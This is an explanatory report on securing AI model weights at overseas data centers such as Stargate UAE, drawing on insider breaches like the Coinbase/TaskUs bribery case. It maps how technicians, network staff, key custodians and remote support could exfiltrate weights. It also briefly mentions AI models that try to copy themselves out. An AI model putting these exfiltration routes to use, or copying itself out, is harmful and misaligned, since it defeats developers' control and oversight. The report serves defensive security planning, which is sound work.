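# Protecting AI Model Weights in Data Centers Abroad: Lessons from Insider Breaches and Audits in Offshore IT Work

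## Model weights, data centers abroad and the insider problem

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which takes an enormous amount of computation on text and other data. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Developers are now starting to run their most capable models in data centers in other countries, where local technicians, guards and contractors work close to the machines that hold the weights. Any of these people could become an insider, meaning a person with authorized access who misuses it or lets someone else use it. Companies in other industries have moved IT and customer-service work abroad for more than twenty years, and have had to deal with bribed employees, false identities and audits that missed fraud.

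### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the study by the American nonprofit RAND that gave the field its scale of security levels, compares the two. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might infer from the weights.

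A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. A company can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but stolen weights lose value to a thief only as newer models overtake them. By mid-2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

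Unauthorized use of a model is a lesser loss than theft of its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic can shut off access to a running model once it finds the route, but it could not shut off a copied file of the weights.

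The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and RAND expects this size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes a little over two hours, which leaves time to respond to an alarm if somebody is watching the link. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive that a technician could carry out in a pocket.

### How weights reach a site that only runs a model

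A data center that answers users' requests needs all of the model's weights, but not the training data or the research code. The developer copies the weight file to the site over an encrypted connection or on physical media, and the site stores it, normally in encrypted form. When the operator starts the model, a server obtains the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A large model fills the memory of many accelerators, and the weights stay there as long as the model is in service.

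Encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk, but on an ordinary server the administrator can read them once they are decrypted. The main defense is confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's administrator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, calls for the weights to arrive encrypted and be decrypted only inside the accelerator. Current chips fall short of that. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial chips don't design against physical attacks, even though someone with physical access to the machine is one of the main worries at a site abroad.

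### The parties at a site, and Stargate UAE

A third-country data center is outside both the developer's home country and the country that might steal the weights. The developer owns the weights. A cloud company may own the servers and rent them out. The operator, often not the developer, runs the data center day to day. A building owner may provide the space, power and cooling, while maintenance vendors send people to repair equipment that nobody considers sensitive. RAND gives the example of the American retailer Target, where thieves got into the network through the heating and cooling system and took the financial data of 110 million customers. The laws of the host state, the country where the data center is located, bind everyone who works there.

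Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, involves most of these parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as the first deployment abroad of the company's Stargate infrastructure program, with one gigawatt planned and the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus based on an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments, and the Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to both Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the Emirati president's website, and SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the partners' joint release. Cisco supplies security and network equipment.

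The developer is therefore one of the operators, which gives it more control than a tenant would have. But an operator can hire local subcontractors to swap disks and guard doors, so it is unclear from the published roles who will have physical access to the machines.

The host state is harder to separate from the companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Abu Dhabi's government is also OpenAI's customer, and funds from the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. RAND lists investment as one way to attack a developer, because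 an investor can later use its leverage to obtain access. None of this is evidence that the UAE wants anyone's weights. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and it has a great deal to lose from a theft. But a developer that suspected its builder, G42, would find it awkward to report this to a government whose security adviser controls the company.

As of December 2026 the site is partly built. In the war that began in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March. Iran's armed forces then published a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September, according to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials planned to continue the first phase under added protection, spread the later phases over several locations and perhaps put some facilities underground.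 G42 said that work was progressing as planned. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. A finished building still needs working accelerators to run a model. If the later phases are spread out, each new location will have its own guards, vendors and technicians to check.

### Five security levels and the attackers they answer

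RAND rates systems from SL1 to SL5 by the kind of attacker they can probably stop. RAND drew up the measures for each level after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Where insiders stand |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Outside the threat model |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Outside the threat model, though among the biggest remaining risks |
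| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Enter the scale here: few people with access, several people to approve sensitive actions, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

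Thiergart and colleagues estimate that an SL5 attacker would have a budget of up to $1 billion and mount an effort comparable to a thousand specialists working for years. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and the task force behind the draft aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

SL3 in the table covers insiders only when they act alone or for a criminal group. A technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of a state operation, which belongs at SL4 or SL5 however junior the technician is. For most of its analysis, RAND assumed that a foreign state was trying to steal weights in secret. It warned that organizations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. A data center abroad can be in that situation even when its developer is based elsewhere.

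The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed on whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Nobody has tested the upper levels against the attackers they are meant to stop, so those levels are best treated as informed judgment.

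### Offshoring, outsourcing and four kinds of insider harm

Offshoring means moving work to another country, into the company's own office or a contractor's. Business-process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another firm to do routine work such as customer support, often from abroad. A bank can offshore without outsourcing by opening its own IT office in Bangalore, or outsource without offshoring by hiring a call-center company in its home city. When a company does both, people it did not hire, working under managers it does not supervise, open its customers' records every working day. An AI developer that keeps its model weights in another company's data center abroad similarly depends on people it did not hire.

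The harm that such people can do, or let happen, falls into four kinds.

Bribed staff are real employees, working under their own identities, whom an outsider pays or persuades to help. Criminals bribed support agents working abroad for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. RAND points out that bribers need not reveal their identity. An intelligence service can pose as a company that pays people to try a new product, or as a campaigner whose cause the employee shares. This group also includes employees who sell access on their own initiative and those whom criminals threaten, because the employer still faces a genuine employee turned by outside pressure.

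Impostors get a job or a badge under a false identity. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Intelligence services also train promising candidates years before they apply, and these candidates' papers may be genuine even though they are secretly loyal to the service.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to staff who mean no harm but are careless or tricked. In 2008, for example, malware entered the US Department of Defense from a USB device that someone had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East.

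The last group is staff compelled by a state. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centers across the country, where they held resisting employees at gunpoint. Compulsion is usually less overt, and may take the form of a lawful order that a law-abiding employee would obey. A country other than the host state can also compel staff by threatening relatives who still live within its reach.

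Each kind of insider threat gets past a different defense. An identity check can expose an impostor but won't stop an honest technician from taking a bribe in the third year of the job. Training helps against tricks. Neither does much when staff are forced to cooperate, so the protection has to come from giving local staff nothing useful to hand over. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer threat, AI models that try to copy themselves out, which no background check on people will catch.

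### Which weights, which site, which conditions

Someone at the developer, the cloud company or a government has to decide which weights may go to which site, and on what conditions. Keeping all weights out of sites abroad has drawbacks. OpenAI says up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of Stargate UAE, and without that site the company would have to find the capacity elsewhere. The need for protection also varies by model. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them, whereas the theft of a developer's strongest unreleased model could hand a rival state years of work. Smaller and older models fall between these cases, and a developer might reasonably send them to a site it would not trust with its best. US export rules affect part of the decision, chiefly through the chips, and leave much of the rest to the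 parties' contracts.

The decision also has to come early. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as building construction and chip security features, because nobody can add them at short notice. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE are already standing. The later phases can still be redesigned, but public discussion of that redesign has so far been about missiles and drones.

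## How far evidence from outsourced offices applies to model weights

Researchers' collections of insider cases are good evidence of how insiders operate and what they take. They cannot show how often staff at sites abroad steal from clients, which anyone approving such a site would want to know. Very few of the cases involve anything resembling a file of model weights.

### What the counts contain

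Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have collected insider cases since 2001. Their CERT insider-threat database held more than 3,000 incidents by 2021 (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), but only a small part of it concerns outsourcing. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) searched the roughly 300 cases then on file for insiders who worked for a "trusted business partner", an outside firm or person whose contract gives them access to the victim's data or systems. They found 45. Individual contractors, consultants and temporary staff accounted for 34, and employees of firms that provided an outsourced service accounted for 11.

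Those 11 people are the closest match in the database to call-center staff. All still had their jobs and used access they were supposed to have. Nine committed fraud and two stole intellectual property. In a case that Weiland and colleagues present as typical, a poorly paid claims processor noticed that expedited claims skipped the usual second approval. Over several months she approved more than 60 false claims, worth over $75,000, for her boyfriend and his friends, until a manager at the client noticed the number of expedited claims during a routine audit.

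The 34 contractors and temporary workers behaved differently. Twenty-seven had technical jobs, and most of the group got in without authorization, for example through an account left open after their departure. Twenty-two sabotaged systems, usually out of revenge, and eight stole intellectual property. So in 2010 the database held ten thefts of intellectual property by business partners of any kind.

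The Software Engineering Institute's later count, *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), put partners at a larger share, 20% of insiders. Of those partners, 59% worked for an outside organization, compared with 24% in 2010. These increases may reflect growth in outsourcing, but the institute also warns that its categories change over time, and it published the percentages without the number of cases behind them.

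The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from all causes in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. A third party was involved in 48% of the breaches. The share was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

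The 48%, a threefold rise in two years, can include more than breaches by bribed contractors. Verizon links the rise to companies' growing reliance on outsiders for both services and software, so a break-in through a software supplier also counts. Its category for people who abuse their access, "privilege misuse", fell from 7% of breaches to 3%. The number of such cases fell much less sharply, from about 850 (7% of the previous year's 12,195 breaches) to about 660 (3% of 22,000).

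Sokol and Wang, in *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, call the empirical work on threats and vulnerabilities "quite limited". The study in their review that comes closest to measuring insider risk used one financial institution's system logs and found that features such as an application's value and visibility could predict its exposure to unauthorized access. None of the threat studies they describe compares outsourced staff with a company's own.

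### Why known cases give no rate

To compare how likely contractors and employees are to steal, we need to know how many people in each group could have stolen, as well as how many did. Weiland and colleagues mention a survey in which executives named contractors and temporary staff as their greatest internal risk. They respond that such workers committed only about a tenth of the cases on file, and that direct employees were more often the culprits. The count is correct, but it doesn't show that a contractor is less likely to steal than an employee, because most companies have more employees than contractors.

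The 45 partner cases, about 15% of the total, don't show whether partner staff are riskier than direct employees, because nobody counted the people with access to sensitive systems. If 15% of those people worked for partners, the two groups would be equally risky. If only 5% did, partner staff would be more than three times as risky, and if 30% did, less than half as risky.

Many thefts are also missing from the count. CERT's *Insider Threat Database Structure* limits the collection to incidents at US organizations in which a US court found the insider guilty, and Gardner and colleagues also include insiders whom a court found liable in a civil case. The Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that its statistics leave out insiders who escaped detection. The restriction to American cases matters even more for a site abroad. If a technician in Manila sold a client's files and his employer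 dismissed him, or a Philippine court tried him, he would not appear. Because of these selection rules, the best-known database of insider crime contains almost nothing about offshore staff.

Surveys suggest that the court cases leave out many incidents. Gardner and colleagues cite one by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 60% of the organizations had at least twenty insider incidents in a single year. CERT took two decades to collect 3,000. The respondents probably included careless mistakes that never reach court, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

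Companies also keep quiet about what they find. Verizon complains of a "culture of secrecy" around breaches, which often leaves it without the details of a case. Sokol and Wang describe research in which companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to have reported breaches. Such companies may have weaker security, or they may look harder and disclose more. Published counts don't show which explanation is right, and a site that reports no incidents may be safe or may have nobody checking for them.

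Intellectual-property theft is probably overrepresented among the missing cases. Fraud takes money that someone eventually notices is gone, as the manager at the insurance client did, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. The thefts most like the theft of weights are therefore the least likely to be discovered, and the two intellectual-property cases among the 11 outsourced workers are better read as a minimum.

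### Insiders at home

Since the database can't compare offshore staff with staff at home, the claim that offshore staff are riskier has to be tested against individual cases. The most important one for AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google as a direct employee in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents and uploaded them to his personal account on Google's own cloud service. The documents described the chips, network cards and software of the data centers where Google trains and runs its large models. Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer adapted from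 Google's designs. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned within two weeks.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He found that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google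 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). By then Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding copied documents, not model weights, and he needed no great skill to do it. He began three years after Google hired him in 2019 and continued for about a year, at the headquarters of one of the world's most capable technology companies. A background check at hiring could not have found a plan that prosecutors date to 2022.

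Cases like his occurred earlier in other industries. The investigations firm Kroll describes Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer who received four years in prison in 2012 for stealing trade secrets from Motorola. It also quotes the head of the FBI's Indiana office as saying that the vast majority of the trade-secret and economic-espionage cases investigated there involved an employee with legitimate access. The US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company who stole technology for detecting missile launches.

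These cases show that the danger also exists inside the United States. They don't show that staff abroad are equally safe, because American prosecutors can most easily reach people who live in the United States. Links to China are prominent in the cases partly because of where investigators look. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. Convictions are therefore a bad guide to which nationality, or which country's workforce, is likely to steal.

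A developer has less power over what happens after a theft abroad, whether or not people there are less honest. In the Ding case, Google worked with American investigators, an American court tried him, and the US government could add sanctions. If the thief works at a site abroad, the developer depends on the host state's police and courts, and on an operator that may not want to publicize the incident.

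### A call center and a weight store compared

Most of the evidence from offshore offices concerns people who handle customer data and payments. Some differences between that work and storing model weights suggest that weights face a higher risk, while others suggest a lower one.

| | Call center | Weight store | How the offshore record misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the asset | A few kilobytes per customer | Up to terabytes, of use only as a whole | Overstates what a worker can carry out unaided |
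| People who need access | Every agent, all day | Almost nobody needs to read the file | Overstates the number of possible thieves, understates the power of each |
| Value to a state | Usually low | Potentially very high | Understates the attacker |
| Reversing the harm | Partly possible | Not possible | Understates the loss and flatters controls that work late |
| Host-state power | Seldom a factor | Possibly decisive | Leaves out most of the risk |

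Bribed agents in the Coinbase case photographed customer records on their screens, but this method would be far too slow for copying a large file of model weights. In a call center, one screen can show everything a fraudster needs to know about a customer, so 200 photographs can mean 200 victims. If a worker with access to model weights took 200 photographs a day, each showing about 3 kilobytes of text, they would capture 600 kilobytes a day. At that rate, copying an illustrative 2-terabyte file would take about 3.3 million days, or some 9,000 years. A thousand workers would need about nine years.

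Bribery is also a risk for model weights, even though photographing a screen would not capture them. A bribed worker could plug in a portable drive and, at one gigabyte per second, copy the whole file in about 33 minutes. The worker might also approve someone else's login or look away while a stranger opened a rack. Limits on outgoing data make a file this large slow to steal over the network, but only as long as nobody bribes the people who maintain those limits.

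A camera is still useful for stealing smaller amounts of information. At the same pace, photographing Ding's 2,000 pages would have taken ten days. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so one photograph could capture it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for RAND, that weights can stay on secured servers, while the techniques and design know-how behind a model can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A developer has good reason to keep that know-how away from a site that only runs a model.

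Every call center agent has to open customer records all day, but a data center can run a model without anyone reading its weights, so far fewer people need access. The strictest of RAND's experts would limit it to the low tens of people. With fewer people to target, a briber has fewer chances, so in this respect the risk to weights is lower than the offshore record suggests.

But each person at a weight store can do more damage than a call-center agent. The contractors in the CERT study are a better comparison, as most had technical jobs and many exploited forgotten or improvised accounts. The Software Engineering Institute describes a subcontractor at an energy management facility who still had access after a dispute with his employer. He broke the glass over an emergency power button and shut down the computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids. That was sabotage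 rather than theft, but it shows what someone can do with physical access and no right to log in.

The official number of people with access may also be too low. In another of the institute's cases, a company's trade secrets went to a document-imaging firm for copying before a lawsuit. An overworked employee there informally brought in a young relative to help, and the relative posted the secrets online, at a cost of about $25 million. Neither the imaging firm nor the law firm in charge of the documents knew he had them.

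**Value to a state.** Most thieves in offshore offices have sold to criminals. In Verizon's data, 98% of breaches at financial and insurance companies had a financial motive and 3% involved espionage. In manufacturing, where there are more designs to steal, the espionage share was 15%. A criminal will pay a call-center agent no more than the stolen customer data will earn, but a state seeking model weights has no such limit. A $1 million bribe would be about 0.5% of the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train.

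How actively states are trying to steal weights is harder to establish. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI laboratories, and he cites the indictment in the Google case among the FBI's successes. That example has since been weakened by the judge's ruling, which found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The argument for planning against states rests mainly on how valuable the weights would be to them, with little support from public cases. It is still a good argument, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep its thefts from becoming public.

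A company can refund a defrauded customer and replace a card number, though it can't change the customer's date of birth. Losses from fraud also build up over time. The claims processor stole between $100 and $1,500 at a time, so an audit that caught her after several months still prevented further theft. With model weights, the first complete copy does nearly all the damage. Checks made weeks later have a respectable record against fraud, but they would reveal a theft of weights too late to limit the harm.

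Newer models overtake stolen weights fairly quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a theft a rival could train an equally good model with an eighth of the original computation. The thief's advantage shrinks over that time, but two years can matter a great deal to a state, and the developer can't shorten them.

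Past cases are least useful for judging the threat from a host government, and relying on them here would lead to too little caution. The CERT cases took place in the United States, where the government was prosecuting the insider, so they can't show what happens when the host government wants the asset itself or yields to another state that does. Ordinary call-center cases are little help either, because a government seldom wants a bank's customer files badly enough to force its way in. A host government with its own stake in the site may guard it better than any outsourcing firm would, but the developer can't independently verify that protection, and the government can withdraw it.

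State involvement is also hard to prove afterwards. In the Ding case, investigators had Google's cooperation and access to the suspect, but prosecutors still could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. A developer that detected a suspicious login at a site abroad would have to decide whether to cut off the operator on much weaker evidence.

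## Working out who at the site could reach the weights

A site's access list shows who may log in to the machines, but it usually omits the guard who can admit a stranger, the engineer who comes twice a year to repair a server, and the support worker in another country who can reset an administrator's password. Whoever approves the site needs a longer list that records, for each role, what the person can access, what they could do alone or with a partner, and what an outsider might offer them to do it.

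### Readable weights and a way out

A thief needs the weights in readable form and a way to get a very large file out of the building. Someone whose job provides both can steal the weights without help. Someone with only one of them can help another person steal the weights, and someone with neither may still be able to shut the site down.

It is best to trace where the file goes before consulting the staff chart. The weights pass through the delivery link or drive, the storage and the accelerators' memory, but they can also end up in backups, on failed disks awaiting disposal, and in crash dumps, the diagnostic files a server writes when a program fails. The encryption key travels separately, from the system that stores it to the server that uses it. For each of these places, the reviewer lists everyone who can touch the equipment, log in to it or give someone else the right to do so. People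 who grant access are easy to overlook because they may never use it themselves.

Guards control doors, badges and bag searches. They cannot read anything on the machines, but they can let a stranger in or allow someone to take a drive out. Cleaners with a badge for the machine halls can do much the same. The crews who run power and cooling usually work outside the halls, where they can disrupt operations but cannot reach the weights.

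**Hardware technicians** replace disks, memory and accelerators. If the operator has properly encrypted the storage, a technician who removes a disk cannot read the weights without the key. Otherwise, the technician can steal them without help. Technicians can also load altered firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, and so give someone else access.

**Network staff** set the limits on outgoing data, so they can let stolen weights leave the site. Some clusters encrypt traffic between sites but leave it readable between machines in the same hall. In those clusters, a network engineer could copy the weights by duplicating the traffic while a server loads them from storage.

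Administrators with a badge for the hall can copy the decrypted weights to a portable drive without help, while those who work remotely must first get past the limits on outgoing data. Confidential computing would stop both groups from reading the weights if it worked as designed.

**Key custodians** approve the release of encryption keys. A key is useless without the encrypted weights, but a custodian could decrypt them with the help of a technician who had stolen a disk containing the file. Limits on outgoing data would not stop them, because the technician could carry the disk out of the site.

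**Remote support** staff may never visit the site, but many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff elsewhere restart the machine or reinstall its software. A help-desk worker who can reset passwords can give an outsider access to an administrator's account. Remote support is the job on the list closest to call-center work.

**Vendor engineers** come when a machine malfunctions, so they may get administrator rights on a live server and take diagnostic files away with them. During a visit, an engineer may be able to both read the weights and take them off the site. The engineer may work for a supplier that has no contract with the developer.

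The reviewer should then count people, because one post can require several. A guard post that operates around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. That is 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for leave and training. Eight such posts need about 40 guards, and an outsider could approach any of them.

### What Coinbase and TaskUs admit

The Coinbase theft is an example of such an approach. Support agents at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, cannot move customers' money, but they can see names, balances and identity documents, which a criminal can use to impersonate the company and persuade customers to send their funds. TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing firm, has supplied Coinbase with agents since 2017, some of them in Indore, in central India.

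Coinbase (2025) said in a May 2025 filing with the US securities regulator that someone had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect data from its systems. The company had already caught and dismissed staff who opened records without a business reason, but concluded that their actions were part of a single campaign only after it received a demand for money by email on May 11. The thieves had obtained images of passports and driver's licenses, account balances, transaction histories, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and internal documents, including training material. They did not get passwords or private keys. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the company refused to pay the $20 million they demanded and offered the same sum as a reward.

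The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) lists 69,461 people affected and "insider wrongdoing" as the cause. It dates the breach to December 26, 2024, almost five months before customers learned of it.

Coinbase first estimated that the theft would cost $180 million to $400 million. It recorded $307 million in related expenses in a single quarter, according to its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). By the end of 2025 it had paid $311.2 million in cash for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That comes to about $4,500 per person affected.

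TaskUs admits much less. It says it identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that a wider criminal campaign had recruited them and also hit other firms serving the same client. A spokesperson also confirmed that in January 2025 the company laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore (Weiss and Roberts, 2025, *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*).

### What the lawsuit alleges

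Other details come from former employees, unnamed sources and a lawsuit that Coinbase customers brought against TaskUs. Five former employees told Reuters that TaskUs caught a worker in India photographing her work computer with her own phone, according to Claims Journal's *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025). Weiss and Roberts cite one unnamed source who put pay at $500 to $700 a month. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, gives a reported figure of less than $5,000 a year, or under $420 a month.

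*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) summarizes the customers' amended complaint, which makes the broadest allegations. The plaintiffs allege that one agent in Indore agreed in September 2024 to sell customer data, and that she and an accomplice then recruited colleagues. They say the criminals paid $200 per photograph and that she took as many as 200 on some days. Citing a former employee, the plaintiffs say that team leaders and operations managers took part. They also claim that TaskUs dismissed the Indore staff because it could not tell who was involved, and later fired the human-resources team that had investigated.

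In a passage republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, the plaintiffs also describe "circles of disconnected TaskUs employees", groups that did not know about each other, so that the thefts could continue if the company caught one member. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports that the plaintiffs put the bribes at $500,000 or more, equal to the yearly pay of over 100 staff in India.

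TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two thieves. It has also accused Coinbase employees of involvement, without giving details. The plaintiffs' first complaint put the number of dismissals at 300, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase’s Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach* (2025), but TaskUs confirmed 226. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* attributes several of the claims to "prosecutors", but they come from private plaintiffs seeking damages. TaskUs has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to the docket-tracking service PacerMonitor (2025). Customers' separate suits against Coinbase were still in pretrial proceedings in February 2026, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*. The criminal side has also moved slowly. Coinbase's chief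 executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India only in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

Some of the alleged numbers are hard to reconcile. At $200 each, $500,000 would pay for 2,500 photographs. But the plaintiffs say that one agent's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers, which would have earned her more than $2 million at one customer per photograph. The criminals may have paid for only some of the pictures, or many pictures may have shown several customers. The plaintiffs' $500,000 estimate is also a minimum, and it could be far too low.

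The company's account also leaves a gap. Two agents who each photographed 200 customers every working day would need about 174 working days, or eight months, to cover 69,461 people, but the plaintiffs' timeline runs for about five months. Either more than two people at TaskUs were stealing, or much of the data came from the other providers that TaskUs mentions. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also succeeded at other outsourcing firms, which gives some support to the second explanation.

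### Citibank customers and Mphasis, 2005

Twenty years earlier, call center staff in Pune, India, used a different method to steal from American customers of Citibank. They worked for the outsourcing arm of Mphasis, an Indian IT company. Agents were not authorized to see customers' PINs, so they gained customers' trust on the phone, offered to help with a problem and got them to reveal the numbers. The group then moved money into Pune accounts that accomplices had opened under false names. Press reports in April 2005 put the loss at about $350,000 from four customers. The customers noticed the missing money, and police traced the transfers to the accounts.

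A list based only on system permissions would have cleared these agents, because the bank's computers never showed them a PIN. They got it from the people who knew it. At a weight store, a remote support worker could call an administrator during an outage and ask for a login code "to get the servers back". The list should record what each role can open and whose requests the key custodians and administrators are used to obeying. A PIN is short enough to memorize, so a search at the door would not have found it.

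### Broad access, recruiters and colluding teams

In both cases the thieves held low-paid jobs that put them in contact with many customers. Call centers usually address this risk by limiting what each agent can see, for example by letting an agent open only the account of the customer on the line. This would have sharply cut the Coinbase losses, because agents could not have browsed thousands of accounts. It protects weights less, because every group of accelerators that runs the model holds a complete copy. A technician whose badge opens one rack instead of 600 may still be able to reach all the weights. For a site that holds weights, it is more useful to limit who can get them in readable form.

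In the Coinbase case, outsiders sought out staff to bribe. In a video that the law firm Silver Miller transcribed, Coinbase describes attackers approaching agents abroad in search of "a weak link". A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his group bribed the agents, collected the data and passed it to others who specialized in deceiving customers. Two security researchers found him credible, but nobody has confirmed his identity. If the work is divided this way, a foreign intelligence service could buy access from a criminal group, and the bribed technician might never learn who the final buyer was.

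The recruits did not need special skills to steal training material and internal messages that would have helped an impostor sound like a Coinbase employee. A site's repair procedures and rack plans could be just as useful to someone posing as a vendor engineer, so the list should include people who can open such documents even if they never go near a server.

Collusion would also work differently at a weight store. Each extra agent in Indore brought more customer records, so the alleged conspiracy had reason to keep growing, which made discovery more likely. A thief who wants weights needs only one or two people in the right roles, and a conspiracy that small is harder to notice. The reviewer should therefore mark which people share a shift, a supervisor, a labor agency or a home, since a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action fails if the same person can bribe both. Managers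 who approve access for their own teams need particular attention, because team leaders in Indore allegedly took part in the thefts they should have noticed.

These problems may also recur at the same supplier. In a 2022 class action, plaintiffs similarly alleged that TaskUs employees had stolen data about customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*. A list of who can reach the weights should therefore include each supplier's earlier incidents next to the roles it supplies.

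### Higher pay as a defense

Sergio Garcia, the founder of a crypto investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that support agents are the weakest point in the chain because they have an economic reason to accept a bribe. He seems to be right, since an agent earning $500 to $700 a month could exceed that with three or four photographs at $200 each.

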